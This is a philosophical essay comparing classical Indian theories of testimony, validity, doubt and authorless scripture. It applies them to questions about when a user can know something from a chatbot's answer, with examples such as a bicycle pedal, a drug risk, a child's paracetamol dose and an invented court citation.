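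A defender of the Veda used a much easier test, arguing that because the Vedic sentence "Fire is the remedy for cold" is true, the Veda's other sentences must be true as well. Dharmakirti compared this to tasting one fruit and concluding that every fruit of that colour tastes the same, or to finding one grain of rice cooked and concluding that the whole pot is. Dignaga had already rejected such arguments when Nyaya philosophers used them. Their traditional name is inference "with a remainder" (*sheshavat*), because the unexamined cases might be exceptions.

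The defender of the Veda replied that Buddhists were doing the same thing, and Dharmakirti conceded the point. He said that checking every checkable claim is much better than checking one, but it still leaves the uncheckable claims unverified, so scripture is not a source of knowledge.

The rice argument is better than the fruit argument, however. A cook who bites one grain is usually right about the pot because the same boiling water surrounds all the grains, whereas fruits of one colour can differ in ripeness and variety. Dharmakirti rejects both inferences because both can fail. Someone who accepts probable conclusions could instead ask whether what made the tested claims true also applies to the untested ones. The medical argument does badly on this test, because healers can discover a remedy by trying many plants on many patients, but no amount of this would teach them anything about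 heaven. A Nyaya philosopher could answer that the medical texts came from a seer's insight rather than trial and error, but he would then need evidence for that insight.

Dharmakirti's own tests were also less neutral than they seem. Eltschinger notes that Dharmakirti presented the full test as applying to any scripture but in practice used it against non-Buddhist ones. Dharmakirti counted belief in a permanent soul among the Veda's errors, although this was one of the main points of dispute between Buddhists and their opponents. A person who checks a text against her own beliefs will find mistakes wherever it disagrees with her, whether or not she is right.

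Dharmakirti still thought it reasonable to follow a scripture that had passed the tests. Someone who hopes for a better rebirth has to act in one way or another and has no better guide. Farmers likewise sow without knowing whether a drought will come. Dharmakirti's commentator Shakyabuddhi even called it irrational to act only when certain. So for these Buddhists, a person can have good reason to act on a statement without knowing that it is true.

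### Having knowledge and confirming it

Uddyotakara, who wrote after Dignaga and before Dharmakirti became well known, considered an objection to the Nyaya definition of testimony as the statement of a trustworthy speaker. If the hearer has to know that the speaker is trustworthy, she learns by inference. If she has to know that the statement is true, she must have perceived what it describes for herself. Either way, according to the objection, testimony is not a separate source of knowledge.

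Uddyotakara answered that the hearer does not have to know either of these things. The definition describes the source of her knowledge, which she need not have examined. To use a modern example, a child can see a cat without knowing anything about eyes. Picascia reads Uddyotakara as applying this view both to objects within reach of the senses and to objects beyond them.

Jayanta stated the distinction more explicitly. A hearer who investigates a speaker can confirm that what she learned was knowledge, but "verifying the speaker's credibility does not convert one's testimonial belief into knowledge". If the speaker was trustworthy, the belief was knowledge before she checked. Modern scholars call the initial knowledge first-order and the knowledge she gains by checking second-order, or confirmatory.

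He takes from Kumarila the argument that the inference about credibility comes too late to do what the Buddhists want. A hearer must understand a statement before she can infer that it is true. Statements by trustworthy and untrustworthy people also produce awareness in the same way. She can therefore learn something about her awareness from the inference, but the inference did not produce it.

A Buddhist would reply that taking in a statement is not the same as knowing that it is true. Jayanta insisted that a hearer normally becomes definitely aware that things are a certain way, rather than receiving a vague impression and waiting for proof, and that anyone can confirm this from experience. John Taber argues that Jayanta distinguished grasping what a statement means from grasping that it is true. But Graheli, siding here with Bimal Krishna Matilal and Arindam Chakrabarti, finds no neutral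 stage in Jayanta's account at which the hearer understands a statement without believing it.

The disagreement affects how well Jayanta's reply works. If hearing a statement normally brings belief with it, the hearer believes it before any question of evidence comes up. But Matilal himself mentions that people commonly say they understand what someone means and do not accept it. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing references may understand its next answer without having decided whether to believe it. She needs a reason to believe it, and Jayanta's description of ordinary hearing does not give her one.

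Jayanta also had a practical argument. Patients who demanded proof from their doctors would stay ill, students who doubted every line would never finish a book, and people generally do well by relying on what others tell them. He thought this success would be strange if they had no knowledge. This is awkward for Dharmakirti, who opened one of his books by stating that knowledge comes before the achievement of any human goal. But a belief only has to be true to guide someone successfully. Shriharsha's lucky gambler would have won his bet without knowing. People's success in relying on others suggests that most of what they are told is true, but it does not show that they know it without evidence.

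### An answer the user can check and one she cannot

In a modern application of these views, a woman asks a chatbot which way to turn the left pedal of her bicycle to remove it. The chatbot correctly answers clockwise, the opposite of what most people expect. She then asks whether a drug she has taken for years slightly raises her risk of a stroke. The chatbot says the drug does not. Suppose that this is also correct.

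She can test the first answer in a minute with a wrench, but she has no such test for the second. Even waiting to see whether she has a stroke would not settle it, because strokes have many causes and most people who take a slightly risky drug never have one.

| Philosopher | When she knows about the pedal | When she knows about the drug | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignaga | Once she has evidence that the source is reliable, or has tried it | Once she has evidence that the source is reliable, if its record on checkable matters carries over | The user, who has to establish the record |
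| Dharmakirti | Once she has tried it | Not from the answer or the source's record, though it may be reasonable to act on the answer | The user, who has to verify the claim itself |
| Uddyotakara | At once, if the source is trustworthy | At once, if the source is trustworthy | The source |
| Jayanta | At once, if the source is trustworthy | At once, if the source is trustworthy, but she may need to confirm it before acting | The source, and also the user when a matter is hard to check and mistakes are costly |

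Jayanta made his extra demand when writing about religious acts that take great effort and expense and have results nobody can see. He thought it irrational to perform them without first confirming that the teaching was true. A decision about a drug resembles such acts in these respects.

For Dharmakirti, much depends on whether the drug question counts as radically inaccessible. Medical researchers can investigate it by comparing large groups of patients, which suggests that it does not. But he believed that a Buddha can perceive what ordinary people cannot, so he seems to have judged access by the abilities of the person who needs guidance. If the same standard applies to a patient who cannot do the research herself, she may follow a well-tested source when she has nothing better, though she still would not know that its answer was true.

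In practice she would probably look the drug up elsewhere or ask her doctor. On the Buddhist view, this gives her another statement, whose speaker she would also have to assess. Dignaga would ask about that speaker's record, and Dharmakirti would say that the statement shows only what the speaker meant to convey. Two chatbots that agree may also have learned from the same mistaken web page. If she needs evidence that does not depend on anyone's word, she would have to run something like a clinical trial herself.

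A serious problem for Dharmakirti's position is that, by his standard, most doctors do not know most of medicine, because they learned it from teachers and journals and have not repeated the experiments. It seems better to say that doctors do know these things and that his standard is too high. His objections are still useful as warnings about what a user can learn from an AI's answer alone.

In some ways they apply better to AI answers than to people. Careful wording, a calm tone and a list of references are outward signs of reliability, but a language model can generate them as easily for a false answer as for a true one. A good record may belong to an earlier model that the developer has replaced under the same product name. For his shorter test, Dharmakirti also assumed that nobody makes false statements without a purpose, but a language model can generate one without anyone intending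 to deceive. Jayanta thought a hearer could infer from the sound of speech only that some living being wanted to speak, and a reader can't infer even that from words on a screen.

In one way, though, a model is easier to investigate than a human witness. Researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times, or change one detail and see whether the answer changes, so they do not have to judge its reliability from its manner.

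A user who trusts the answer about the drug because the one about the pedal was right can be compared to someone testing the pot of rice. The same model generated both answers, but that alone doesn't justify trusting the second. Bicycle manuals and repair forums often cover pedals, and anyone who turns one the wrong way soon finds out. Daily experience doesn't correct claims about small, long-term risks in this way, and the people who grade a model's answers in training may be unable to judge them. Whatever made the answer about the pedal right may have had little influence on the answer about the drug.

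### Does the Nyaya view help someone who cannot tell?

A second woman asks the same question about the drug. Her chatbot makes up a false answer in equally good prose, and she believes it. Nyaya philosophers would say that the first woman has knowledge, provided that her source was genuine, and that the second has been fooled by an imitation of testimony. But neither woman can detect this difference, so the advice to rely on genuine testimony is of little use to them.

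The theory does explain what the two women's knowledge depends on, which matters to other people too. Picascia concludes that a hearer's community carries most of the burden on the Nyaya account, while the hearer carries it herself on the Buddhist account. Applied to AI, the Nyaya account places much of the burden on developers, the people who write the pages that AI systems cite, and whoever tests those systems. If they do this well, millions of users can gain knowledge without investigating anything. If each user has to gather her own evidence, as the Buddhist account requires, people with little time or training will know the least.

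On the Nyaya view, a hearer needs no evidence of reliability, but the speaker must still be trustworthy. AI systems come close to meeting the conditions for trustworthiness only on some questions. When a system does not meet them and no trustworthy source backs its answer, the user gains no testimonial knowledge, however natural it was to believe the answer. So a developer could not use Uddyotakara's argument to assure people that they can safely believe whatever its chatbot says.

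The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian epistemology describes two main methods that Nyaya philosophers had for confirming a belief. Someone who wants to confirm an answer can identify the source of her belief, or she can act on the belief and see whether she succeeds. Taking the pedal off is a confirmation of the second kind. With the drug, she can only look into the source, and much of her evidence will be the source's record on matters that someone has been able to check. The medical-text argument relies on the same reasoning, and Dharmakirti's objection to it is as much a problem for a Nyaya philosopher as it was for Dignaga. Jayanta and Dharmakirti would both have her examine the source before making a high-stakes decision about the drug, but they would disagree about whether a good result could show that she had already known the answer.

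## When should a person stop and check a claim?

Someone who checked the source of every answer before using it would never finish, because whatever she learned about that source would come from another source that also needed checking. Mimamsa and Nyaya philosophers agreed that checking has to end somewhere. The Mimamsa philosopher Kumarila and his followers held that a person can rely on a cognition until something counts against it. Nyaya philosophers held that only something outside a cognition can establish its truth, but that a person can act on the cognition before establishing that it is true.

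### Kumarila's argument from the endless series of checks

Kumarila asked whether a cognition gets its validity (*pramanya*) from itself or from something else. Translators use "validity" partly because it is vague. His commentators disagreed about whether he used *pramanya* to mean that the cognition is true or only that a person is entitled to treat it as true.

He asked the same question about invalidity. In a verse quoted in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, a translation of an eighth-century Buddhist work, he argued that validity and invalidity cannot both come from the cognition itself, because they are opposites. He added that they cannot both come from outside, because the cognition would then have no character of its own. He held that validity is intrinsic and invalidity extrinsic.

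Kumarila gives the main argument in verse 47 of the chapter on Vedic commands in his *Shlokavarttika*, a long commentary in verse. Suppose a man sees a jar and needs a second cognition to establish that he saw correctly. That cognition will need a third, and so on without end. An opponent might say that the series stops when the man carries water in the jar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kumarila, he replied that noticing the water is only another cognition. If it can be accepted without support, so could seeing the jar. His commentators liked to say that "the whole world would be blind" if every cognition had to wait for another to justify it.

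This proves that some cognitions must count without a check, but not that all of them must. Feeling water run over one's hands seems harder to get wrong than seeing a jar across a room, so a person might reasonably stop checking once she feels the water. Kumarila would ask how she knows that touch is harder to get wrong here, and her answer would have to rely on other unchecked cognitions.

### What overturns a cognition

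Kumarila recognised two kinds of defeater (*badhaka*). One is a contrary cognition, as when a man takes a shiny object for silver, then turns it over and sees that it is mother-of-pearl. The other is the discovery of a defect in whatever caused the cognition. Keating gives the commentator Parthasarathi's example of someone who sees a yellow shell and then realises that she has an eye disease. She can work out that the yellow came from her eyes, though she has learned nothing new about the shell. With testimony, a hearer may find that things are not as the speaker described them, or that the speaker was ignorant or dishonest.

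A person does not have to go looking for defeaters. Kumarila thought that they usually turn up without effort, and in verse 60 he says that nobody should suspect a defect without evidence of one. An opponent objected that even cognitions people felt sure of have sometimes proved false, so nobody should be confident of any. Umbeka, an early commentator, replied that a rational person does not doubt a clear cognition merely because other cognitions have turned out to be wrong (translated in McCrea 2018, *Justification, Credibility and Truth*).

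A defeater can itself be defeated. Suppose the man who decided that his silver was shell learns that he had examined it under a coloured lamp. He no longer has a reason to reject the silver, so his original cognition counts again. Verse 61 adds that nobody seeks another cognition after three or four, because by then one side has prevailed.

McCrea explains that the "three or four" in the verse refers to rounds of overturning and restoring a cognition, not to how many times a person should check every claim. The number is a rule of thumb, since a new defeater could arise at any time. Kumarila even argued against the idea that later cognitions make an earlier one more valid by agreeing with it. This is hard to accept, because two doctors who examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis give her a better reason to believe it than one doctor does. For Kumarila, a cognition is either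 valid or not, so his theory cannot express this difference, which matters to anyone deciding how much to risk.

His commentators also disagreed about whether the man's cognition of silver was valid before he turned the object over. On McCrea's reading, Umbeka and Parthasarathi took validity to mean truth, so the cognition had only seemed valid. A third commentator, Sucaritamishra, took it to mean the power to convince a person that something is so, so the cognition really was valid until the man saw the mother-of-pearl. McCrea thinks this view fits Kumarila's words best. On this view, no amount of checking can yield more than a cognition that nothing has overturned yet. All three commentators would say that a person who believed a false AI answer, with no sign that anything was wrong, had been reasonable.

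That verdict seems too generous to the reader of an AI answer. Kumarila's rule works well where people discover their mistakes without deliberately checking for them. The man with the shell will discover his mistake when he handles it or tries to sell it, but someone reading a false sentence on a screen won't discover the error just by looking at it longer.

### How Nyaya philosophers ended the series

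In the second century, the Buddhist philosopher Nagarjuna argued that if a person needs a source of knowledge to know anything, she needs another source to confirm that one, and so on without end. Vatsyayana answered that people recognise that they know one thing by perception and another by testimony, and then go about their affairs, which would be impossible if each recognition needed another to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian epistemology describes the resulting practice as accepting a cognition until someone reasonably challenges it.

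When a claim is challenged, a person can identify its source by looking for that source's characteristic merits and flaws, or act on the claim and see whether she succeeds. Gangesha gives the example of someone who sees water, drinks it, and reasons that he would not be quenching his thirst if he had been mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Gangesha, he conceded that some cognitions practically confirm themselves, such as seeing a small fruit in the palm of one's hand.

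Confirmation by success seems circular. Nyaya philosophers held that people succeed because their cognitions are correct, but also that they find out which cognitions are correct by succeeding. Shida (2004), in *The Theory of Truth in the Classical Nyaya System*, compares three attempts to avoid this circularity. Uddyotakara appealed to rebirth, arguing that even a newborn has tested its cognitions in earlier lives, and that because the series of lives has no beginning, there was never a first untested cognition. Shida points out that this doesn't explain mistakes, because someone who had confused shell with silver in earlier lives would have learned to be unsure about silver.

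Jayanta and Vachaspati dropped the assumption that a person has to settle whether a cognition is true before acting on it. Vachaspati, like the Buddhists, pointed to farmers who sow despite the risk of drought. He added that after repeated success with a familiar kind of cognition, people can confirm a new one before acting by recognising that it is of the same kind. Jayanta was more cautious about familiarity. He held that whether a cognition is true is always undetermined at first, because true and false ones are alike in being cognitions, much as a man and a post are alike in being upright. People do not feel this as doubt, and in daily life they act anyway.

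Kumarila could still object that the experience of drinking is only another cognition. A Nyaya philosopher can admit that he does not normally check whether he is really drinking, and add that he would if he woke up thirsty. This makes the two schools nearly indistinguishable in everyday life. Jayanta made much the same point when he said that, where people can see the results for themselves, it is better to leave undecided whether validity is intrinsic or extrinsic.

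### Jayanta's patient and student

Jayanta argued against constant checking on practical grounds, using two cases that Picascia describes. A patient has no independent proof that his prescribed medicine works, and getting some would take a great deal of time and study, during which he would stay ill. A student opens a treatise whose first pages state its subject and purpose. She cannot yet tell whether the book will fulfil that purpose, but she will have a good idea within a few days. If she waited for proof, she would never finish it. Jayanta added that people who scrutinised everything so closely from the start would accomplish nothing.

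Jayanta criticizes doubt that rests only on the thought that any source might be wrong. A patient who doubts his doctor for that reason alone has no evidence against the doctor. If he learned that the doctor's last three patients had been poisoned, he would have a real reason to stop.

The student's case is more convincing. She risks only a few days of reading, whereas the patient risks his health and, even if he recovers, may not know whether the medicine was responsible. He is still sensible to take it, because waiting is dangerous and he cannot get proof. The argument therefore depends on how difficult or dangerous it is to check first. A patient who could confirm the prescription in two minutes would have no excuse for not doing so, and many AI answers are that easy to check.

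Jayanta reversed this advice for Vedic rituals and wanted confirmation first, because the rituals are costly and their results are unseen. His other reason was that rival philosophers' attacks on the Veda's authority were enough to shake a sensible person's confidence.

Rituals are expensive, their results are hidden, and people still disagree about them, but these features can occur separately. For example, people disagree about the best way to boil an egg, but a cook can test the methods herself in ten minutes. The hidden result seems to matter most, because someone who can see the results can start small and learn from her mistakes.

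### What counts as a reason to doubt

Chatterjee, in *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge*, defines doubt as wavering between conflicting ideas about the same object. Vatsyayana's example, in Gangopadhyaya's translation, is someone who cannot decide whether something she sees in the distance is smoke or dust. She has not made a mistake, because she has not yet asserted anything.

The *Nyaya-sutra* (1.1.23) lists five causes of doubt. *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge* illustrates three of them:

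- a property that several things share, as when a tall shape could be a man, a post or a tree trunk
- a property so unusual that it gives no help, as when someone asks whether sound is eternal and finds that neither eternal nor non-eternal things have sound's peculiar character
- conflicting statements, as when philosophers disagree about the soul

The remaining causes of doubt concern observation. A person can see something that isn't there, as when hot air over the ground in summer looks like water, or fail to see something that is there, such as an underground root. Shah notes in *Indian Logic Part 03* that later Nyaya logicians defined doubt by the shared property alone. The *Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha*, a later survey of the Indian schools, keeps the shared property, the unusual property and conflicting statements as causes.

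The shared property is the most troublesome ground for doubt with AI, because true and false answers can have the same fluent, confident wording. If that similarity were enough by itself, it would justify doubting every answer. A user has a more specific reason to doubt when two statements conflict, such as when a chatbot and the manufacturer's manual give different settings for a machine.

### Settling a conflict by hypothetical reasoning

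Nyaya philosophers used hypothetical reasoning (*tarka*) when two opposed claims each seemed to have a source behind them. A person supposes that the rival claim is true and shows that something unacceptable follows. Gangesha used it against someone who doubts that fire causes smoke. If the doubter really doubted this, he would not light a fire to drive away mosquitoes with smoke. Udayana's list of unacceptable results includes circular reasoning and infinite regress, so Kumarila's argument about the jar is a good example of the method.

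Most schools agreed that hypothetical reasoning is not itself a source of knowledge. It can only help decide in favour of a claim that already has some apparent source supporting it.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The chatbot gives a single dose of 150 milligrams per kilogram, but the leaflet in the packet gives 15. If the chatbot were right, the child should take 3,000 milligrams at once, three times the usual maximum single dose for an adult. That is absurd, so the leaflet's figure stands. The method would not have helped if the chatbot had given 20 milligrams per kilogram, because nothing obviously absurd follows from that figure.

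### A recipe, a dose and a court decision

Both theories can be applied to three AI answers: the dose, a bread recipe, and a court decision that a lawyer wants to cite. No classical author discussed anything like them.

| AI answer | What would raise doubt | What would count as a check | When an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | An odd quantity, or a cookbook that disagrees | Comparing recipes, or baking the bread | Within hours |
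| Child's dose | A leaflet that disagrees, or an absurd total | Reading the leaflet or asking a pharmacist | Perhaps only after harm has begun |
| Court decision | No trace of the case, or a ruling that seems too convenient | Finding the decision and reading it | When the judge or the other side looks it up, if anyone does |

Kumarila and Jayanta would both let the cook start baking. If the loaf is too salty, tasting it gives her a contrary cognition, and she has lost only some flour. But a recipe can also contain a claim of the hidden kind. Suppose it tells her to cover raw garlic with oil and leave the jar in a cupboard for a month. The bacterium that causes botulism can grow there without changing the smell or taste, so she should check that step before following it.

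A parent who has no leaflet and notices nothing strange has no defeater, so he may give the dose under Kumarila's rule, but by Jayanta's reasoning he should confirm it first. He can't confirm it by seeing whether the fever comes down, because that may happen after an overdose too. Waiting for signs of liver damage is unsafe, since they often take a day or more to appear and the antidote works best in the first hours. The remaining option is to check the dose with a good source, which he can do in a short phone call to a pharmacist.

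The lawyer cannot test the citation by using it either, because she might win with an invented case if nobody looked it up. She could ask the chatbot whether the case is real, but a second answer from the same system is poor evidence about the first. Nyaya philosophers would want her to trace the claim to its source, the court's own record. Keating argues that even Parthasarathi, who let people rely on cognitions they had not checked, thought that knowing one has knowledge requires separate reasoning.

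If a free database has no record of the case, she has good reason to doubt that the case exists, but the database may be incomplete. If she does find the case, she still has to read it, because a real decision may not support the point the chatbot cited it for.

### Is hallucination a defect in the cause?

Most chatbot users have heard that chatbots make things up. If that counts as knowing of a defect in the cause, Kumarila's default trust would never apply to AI answers. The user would be like a woman who learned of her eye disease before she looked at the shell.

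Umbeka's reply to the sceptic supports the opposite conclusion. He thought it irrational to doubt a clear cognition merely because people sometimes misperceive things or lie. If occasional mistakes justified doubt, Kumarila's principle would protect almost nothing except the Veda, which Mimamsakas thought had no author who could make a mistake.

The eye disease suggests a way to decide between them. It affects colours but not shapes, so the woman can still trust her eyesight to identify the object as a shell. Hallucination is also worse in some areas than in others. A model working without search is more likely to invent a page number or a minor court decision than the boiling point of water. A user who knows of this defect should no longer trust the kinds of answer it affects by default, but she has no comparable reason to distrust the rest.

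The comparison is imperfect, because the disease makes every white thing look yellow, so the woman can conclude that the yellow is false. Hallucination makes only some answers of the kind it affects false. The lawyer can therefore conclude only that her case might be invented, and she can't tell from the wording whether it is. For Kumarila, a doubtful cognition has no validity, so she has to look the case up before relying on it.

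A system that invents one citation in five clearly has a defect, and one that invents one in a million probably does not, but his theory sets no threshold for how often a source must fail to count as defective. It also favours the uninformed, since someone who has never heard of hallucination knows of no defect and may trust everything, while a better-informed person has to check.

Jayanta's advice is better here because it does not depend on what the user knows about the system. She has to ask how soon she would discover a mistake and how much harm it would have done her by then, and she can usually answer both without knowing how a language model works. Kumarila's theory is more useful for deciding when to trust again. A lawyer who gave up on AI citations after an old chatbot invented one may learn that her current system retrieves each decision and links to it. She then has a defeater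 for her old reason for doubt, though she will still want to open the link.

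## Can words give knowledge when no one behind them knows what they say?

Kumarila's rule, that a person may trust a cognition until something overturns it, protects the Veda better than any other text. A hearer can find out that a speaker lied or made a mistake, but Mimamsakas held that the Veda has never had a speaker. If they were right, a sentence can give knowledge even when nobody who knew its content put it into words. A language model also generates sentences that nobody composed, so the Mimamsa argument might seem to cover AI answers too. Nyaya philosophers rejected the argument, but they had trouble with the case of a parrot that happens to speak the truth.

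### The Veda without an author

Mimamsakas called the Veda *apaurusheya*, "not from a person", and as atheists they did not credit it to God either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian epistemology, they viewed the Veda as primordial sound in the ether around the universe. They held that great sages, their minds clear of ordinary thought, heard this sound and memorised it.

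The case that the Veda has no author was partly historical. Nobody remembers one, and every teacher of the Veda learned it from an earlier teacher. Some parts carry a person's name, but Mimamsakas said these people had been famous for teaching them. An opponent could answer that many old songs had authors who have since been forgotten. Mimamsakas replied that people who performed rituals on a text's authority would have made sure to remember who had vouched for it. This is a reason to expect that any author would be remembered, but it hardly proves that there was none.

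On this argument, what the Veda teaches stands as true because nothing can overturn it. When a cognition comes from a sentence, the defects that could overturn it are the speaker's, and the Veda has no author to have them. A contrary cognition can't arise either, because nobody can observe that a sacrifice failed to lead to heaven.

An opponent objected that a statement is true because of its speaker's good qualities, such as knowledge and honesty, so the Veda, which has no speaker, has nothing to make it true. Kumarila answered that a speaker's good qualities only keep out faults, so they are not needed where there are no faults to keep out.

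This answer assumes that sentences are normally true and that only falsehood needs a cause. But a sentence can be false without a faulty speaker. If the wind blew some printed words into the order "Fire is cold", the sentence would be false even though nobody had lied or made a mistake. A Mimamsaka could reply that the wind arranged those words on a particular day, whereas the Veda was never composed at all. That explains why the Veda has no accidental origin, but a sentence that has always existed could still be false.

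According to *The Vedas are authorless*, Kumarila also argued that people can carry out a sacrifice properly only because the Vedic word has meaning, validity and permanence.

### Why Nyaya philosophers wanted a speaker

Nyaya philosophers and theistic Vedantins reasoned that since all everyday sentences have speakers, the Veda has one too. Udayana thought God was the best candidate for its author, or the only one.

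In *Tatparya and its role in verbal understanding*, Ghosh reports a later objection to bringing in God, which is that the intention behind a Vedic sentence may be only that of the teacher who recites it. Nyaya philosophers replied that no teachers existed before the world was first created. If an opponent denied a first creation, the Nyaya philosophers cited the Veda's account of the world's dissolution. This could persuade a Mimamsaka, who accepted the Veda's authority, but not a Buddhist.

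Language models provide an apparent exception to the generalisation from everyday sentences. A model can generate a sentence that nobody has written or thought of before, and a reader understands it at once. This supports the Mimamsa claim that a sentence can have meaning without anyone intending to communicate by it. A Nyaya philosopher could answer that people wrote the training text and gave the words their meanings. That is true, but none of those people meant to assert the new sentence.

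The Mimamsa defence also requires freedom from error, however, and the origin of AI text does not provide it. Models learn patterns from the words of millions of people who could lie and make mistakes, and training adds errors of its own. AI text is also not protected from contrary cognitions, because people can check many AI answers and have found plenty of false ones.

Transmission is different too. Vedic students memorise the text syllable by syllable, and some also learn to recite the words in pairs and in other rearranged orders, which helps expose mistakes. A language model recombines what it learned and can give different answers to the same question.

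### Three conditions on a sentence

Before asking whether a sentence gives knowledge, classical philosophers asked what makes a string of words a sentence at all. They and the grammarians commonly discussed three conditions:

- Syntactic expectancy (*akanksha*): the words need one another to complete the sense. "Bring" leaves a hearer waiting to learn what to bring, and a bare list such as "cow, horse, man" never comes to anything.
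- Contiguity (*asatti*): the words come close enough together. Someone who says "bring" in the morning and "the cow" in the evening has not asked for a cow.
- Semantic fitness (*yogyata*): the meanings can go together. The stock failure is "The gardener is watering the plants with fire."

Gangesha gives a subtler example of failed expectancy, a list that names a cow, the role of grammatical object, and the act of bringing. The list contains every part of "Bring the cow", but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Gangesha explains, the hearer learns only what the separate words mean and not how the things are connected. For Gangesha, expectancy is partly grammatical and partly something the hearer feels when one word leads her to look for the thing another word will name.

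Language models almost always meet the first two conditions. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn which words require which others, so its false answers are usually as well formed as its true ones.

Fitness is harder to define. A list of which meanings go together would soon rule out something true, because people have to be able to report things that nobody has met before. Gangesha therefore defined fitness as the absence of any knowledge that would block the sentence. For example, a hearer who knows that nobody can water plants with fire has knowledge that blocks "He waters the plants with fire."

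He also stated that false sentences can be fit. This makes sense, because a person has to understand a false sentence to know what to check. Jayanta seems to have thought differently. According to Graheli, Jayanta examined language mainly as a means of conveying truths and regarded false statements as improper uses of it.

Gangesha's definition makes fitness depend on the hearer. Suppose a chatbot states that Napoleon telephoned his generals on the morning of Waterloo. Most readers know that telephones came later, so the sentence is unfit for them. If the chatbot gives the wrong number of French cannon, only a specialist will know anything that contradicts it. A reader's knowledge therefore gives her some protection against absurd answers, but people mostly ask about things they do not know.

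### Does a hearer have to know what the speaker meant?

Nyaya philosophers discussed another possible condition, the speaker's intention (*tatparya*). Ghosh gives the later Nyaya definition as the speaker's desire to convey something. Some authors had defined it as *uttering* words with that desire, but this excludes a mute person who means something by writing. The broader definition is also the one that suits text on a screen.

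Listeners often need to know a speaker's intention to settle what the words mean. Ghosh describes a teacher who says only "Door!" to a student. If the door is shut and the power has just failed, he wants it opened, but if it is open and a dust storm is starting, he wants it closed. Even a sentence that makes perfect sense can mislead. A servant who hears "Protect the curd from the crows" and lets a dog eat it has missed that the speaker wanted it protected from dogs too.

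A hearer cannot observe another person's intention, so she must infer it from the situation. Gangesha concluded that she does not need to know the intention in every case, since she normally has to understand a sentence before she can work out why someone said it. Later members of his school tended to disagree. Ghosh sides with them and asks how anyone could recognise a sentence as unambiguous without knowing what the speaker meant. But Gangesha seems right that understanding comes first with notices such as "Wet paint", which people read correctly without thinking about who put them up.

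Vedantins went further and denied that intention is a condition at all. *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge* reports their example of a parrot that imitates phrases such as "Who comes?" The parrot means nothing by them, yet people understand them easily. The Vedantins made the same point about a man who recites the Veda without understanding it.

The user's own question often settles the meaning of an AI answer, as the speaker's situation does in the classical examples. Someone who has just asked about river fishing will read "the bank is steep" correctly, whether or not a language model can intend anything. This explains how the reader understands the answer but gives her no reason to think it is true.

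### The hidden parrot and the mistaken deceiver

Two cases test whether a speaker's knowledge matters once the hearer has understood. Both appear in Das's study of Gangesha on epistemic luck, which is when someone arrives at a truth by accident.

In one case, a hidden parrot strings together words that happen to form a true sentence. A hearer takes the bird for a person and believes the sentence. In another, a man tries to deceive his hearer but is himself mistaken about the facts, so what he tells her is true. Suppose he believes that someone has taken the pot from the next room. To send her on a useless errand, he tells her that the pot is there. It is, so she now has a true belief that he meant to be false.

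Under Vatsyayana's conditions, neither hearer gains knowledge. The parrot knows nothing and has no wish to report anything, while the deceiver is wrong about the pot and is trying to mislead the hearer. Neither is a trustworthy speaker, so their words are only pseudo-testimony, and the hearers are right only by luck, like the person who mistook mist for smoke. Most people would probably agree, at least about the parrot.

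But the verdict was awkward for Nyaya philosophers. Many defined knowledge as true awareness other than memory, and the woman's awareness of the pot fits that definition. But they also traced the truth of any knowledge to a good quality in its causes. For testimony, the obvious good quality is the speaker's knowledge, which is missing in both cases. They therefore had to narrow the definition or find a good quality elsewhere among the causes.

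### Gangesha's two solutions

Das argues that Gangesha kept the definition and accepted that both hearers gain knowledge. Gangesha first explained this by appealing to God. Even when the parrot does not understand what it utters, God knows that the sentence is true, and God's knowledge can take the place of the speaker's.

Later Nyaya authors argued similarly about intention. According to Ghosh, they held that a hearer understands a sentence through the intention behind it, and that a parrot has no intentions of its own. They therefore attributed a parrot's true sentences to God's intention and its false ones, such as a statement that someone is watering with fire, to the trainer's, because God cannot intend a falsehood.

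Ghosh objects that Nyaya philosophers made God a cause of every event, so citing God cannot explain what is special about one event, such as a hearer's coming to understand a particular sentence. He thinks it more natural to say that the parrot repeats what it picked up from its trainer or other people, and that what it says matches the facts by coincidence.

Ghosh is right about this, and the same objection damages the appeal to God's knowledge. If God knows every truth, he also knows when a lucky guess is true, so the appeal gives us no way to distinguish someone who hears a parrot from someone who hears a careful witness. The division of responsibility between God and the trainer is also suspiciously convenient. A trainer surely deserves as much credit for teaching the bird a true sentence as blame for teaching it a false one. Some people divide responsibility for a chatbot's answers in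 a similar way, crediting the machine when an answer is right and blaming the user's wording when it is wrong.

Gangesha's second solution does not need God. On Das's reading, it places the good quality in the sentence's semantic fitness. The parrot's sentence is fit, the hearer understands it correctly, and what she understands is true. It makes no difference how the words came to be in that order or whether anyone knew what they meant. Das calls this position epistemic localism, the view that only the causes closest to the hearer's awareness count, not facts further back such as the speaker's motives.

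This solution has its own difficulty, because fitness cannot explain why a particular sentence gave the hearer a truth if a false sentence can also be fit, as Gangesha said. One response is to distinguish two kinds of fitness. A hearer can understand a sentence as testimony only if she knows of nothing that rules it out. For the sentence to give her knowledge, perhaps there must be nothing that rules it out, whether she knows of it or not. But the second kind of fitness is very close to truth. The theory would then hold, more or less, that a sentence gives knowledge because it is true and the hearer has understood it. That is consistent, but it gives up much of what people want from the word "knowledge", which they usually use to exclude luck.

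### The case against Das's reading

Mukhopadhyay and Stephen Phillips read Gangesha differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Gangesha, Phillips says he thinks that Gangesha still required a trustworthy speaker and gave semantic fitness a broad meaning. On this reading, knowing that the sounds come from a parrot stops a hearer from putting them together as a statement, so she gains no testimonial knowledge.

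Phillips's point is convincing when the hearer can see the parrot, but Das's parrot is behind a curtain, so its hearer does not know of any blocker until she looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian epistemology cites a passage from Gangesha's chapter on testimony that bears on this discovery. She must already have understood something, or she would have had nothing to check, but she discovers that the parrot's speech was only pseudo-testimony. This favours Phillips, because pseudo-testimony does not give knowledge, even before anyone detects it.

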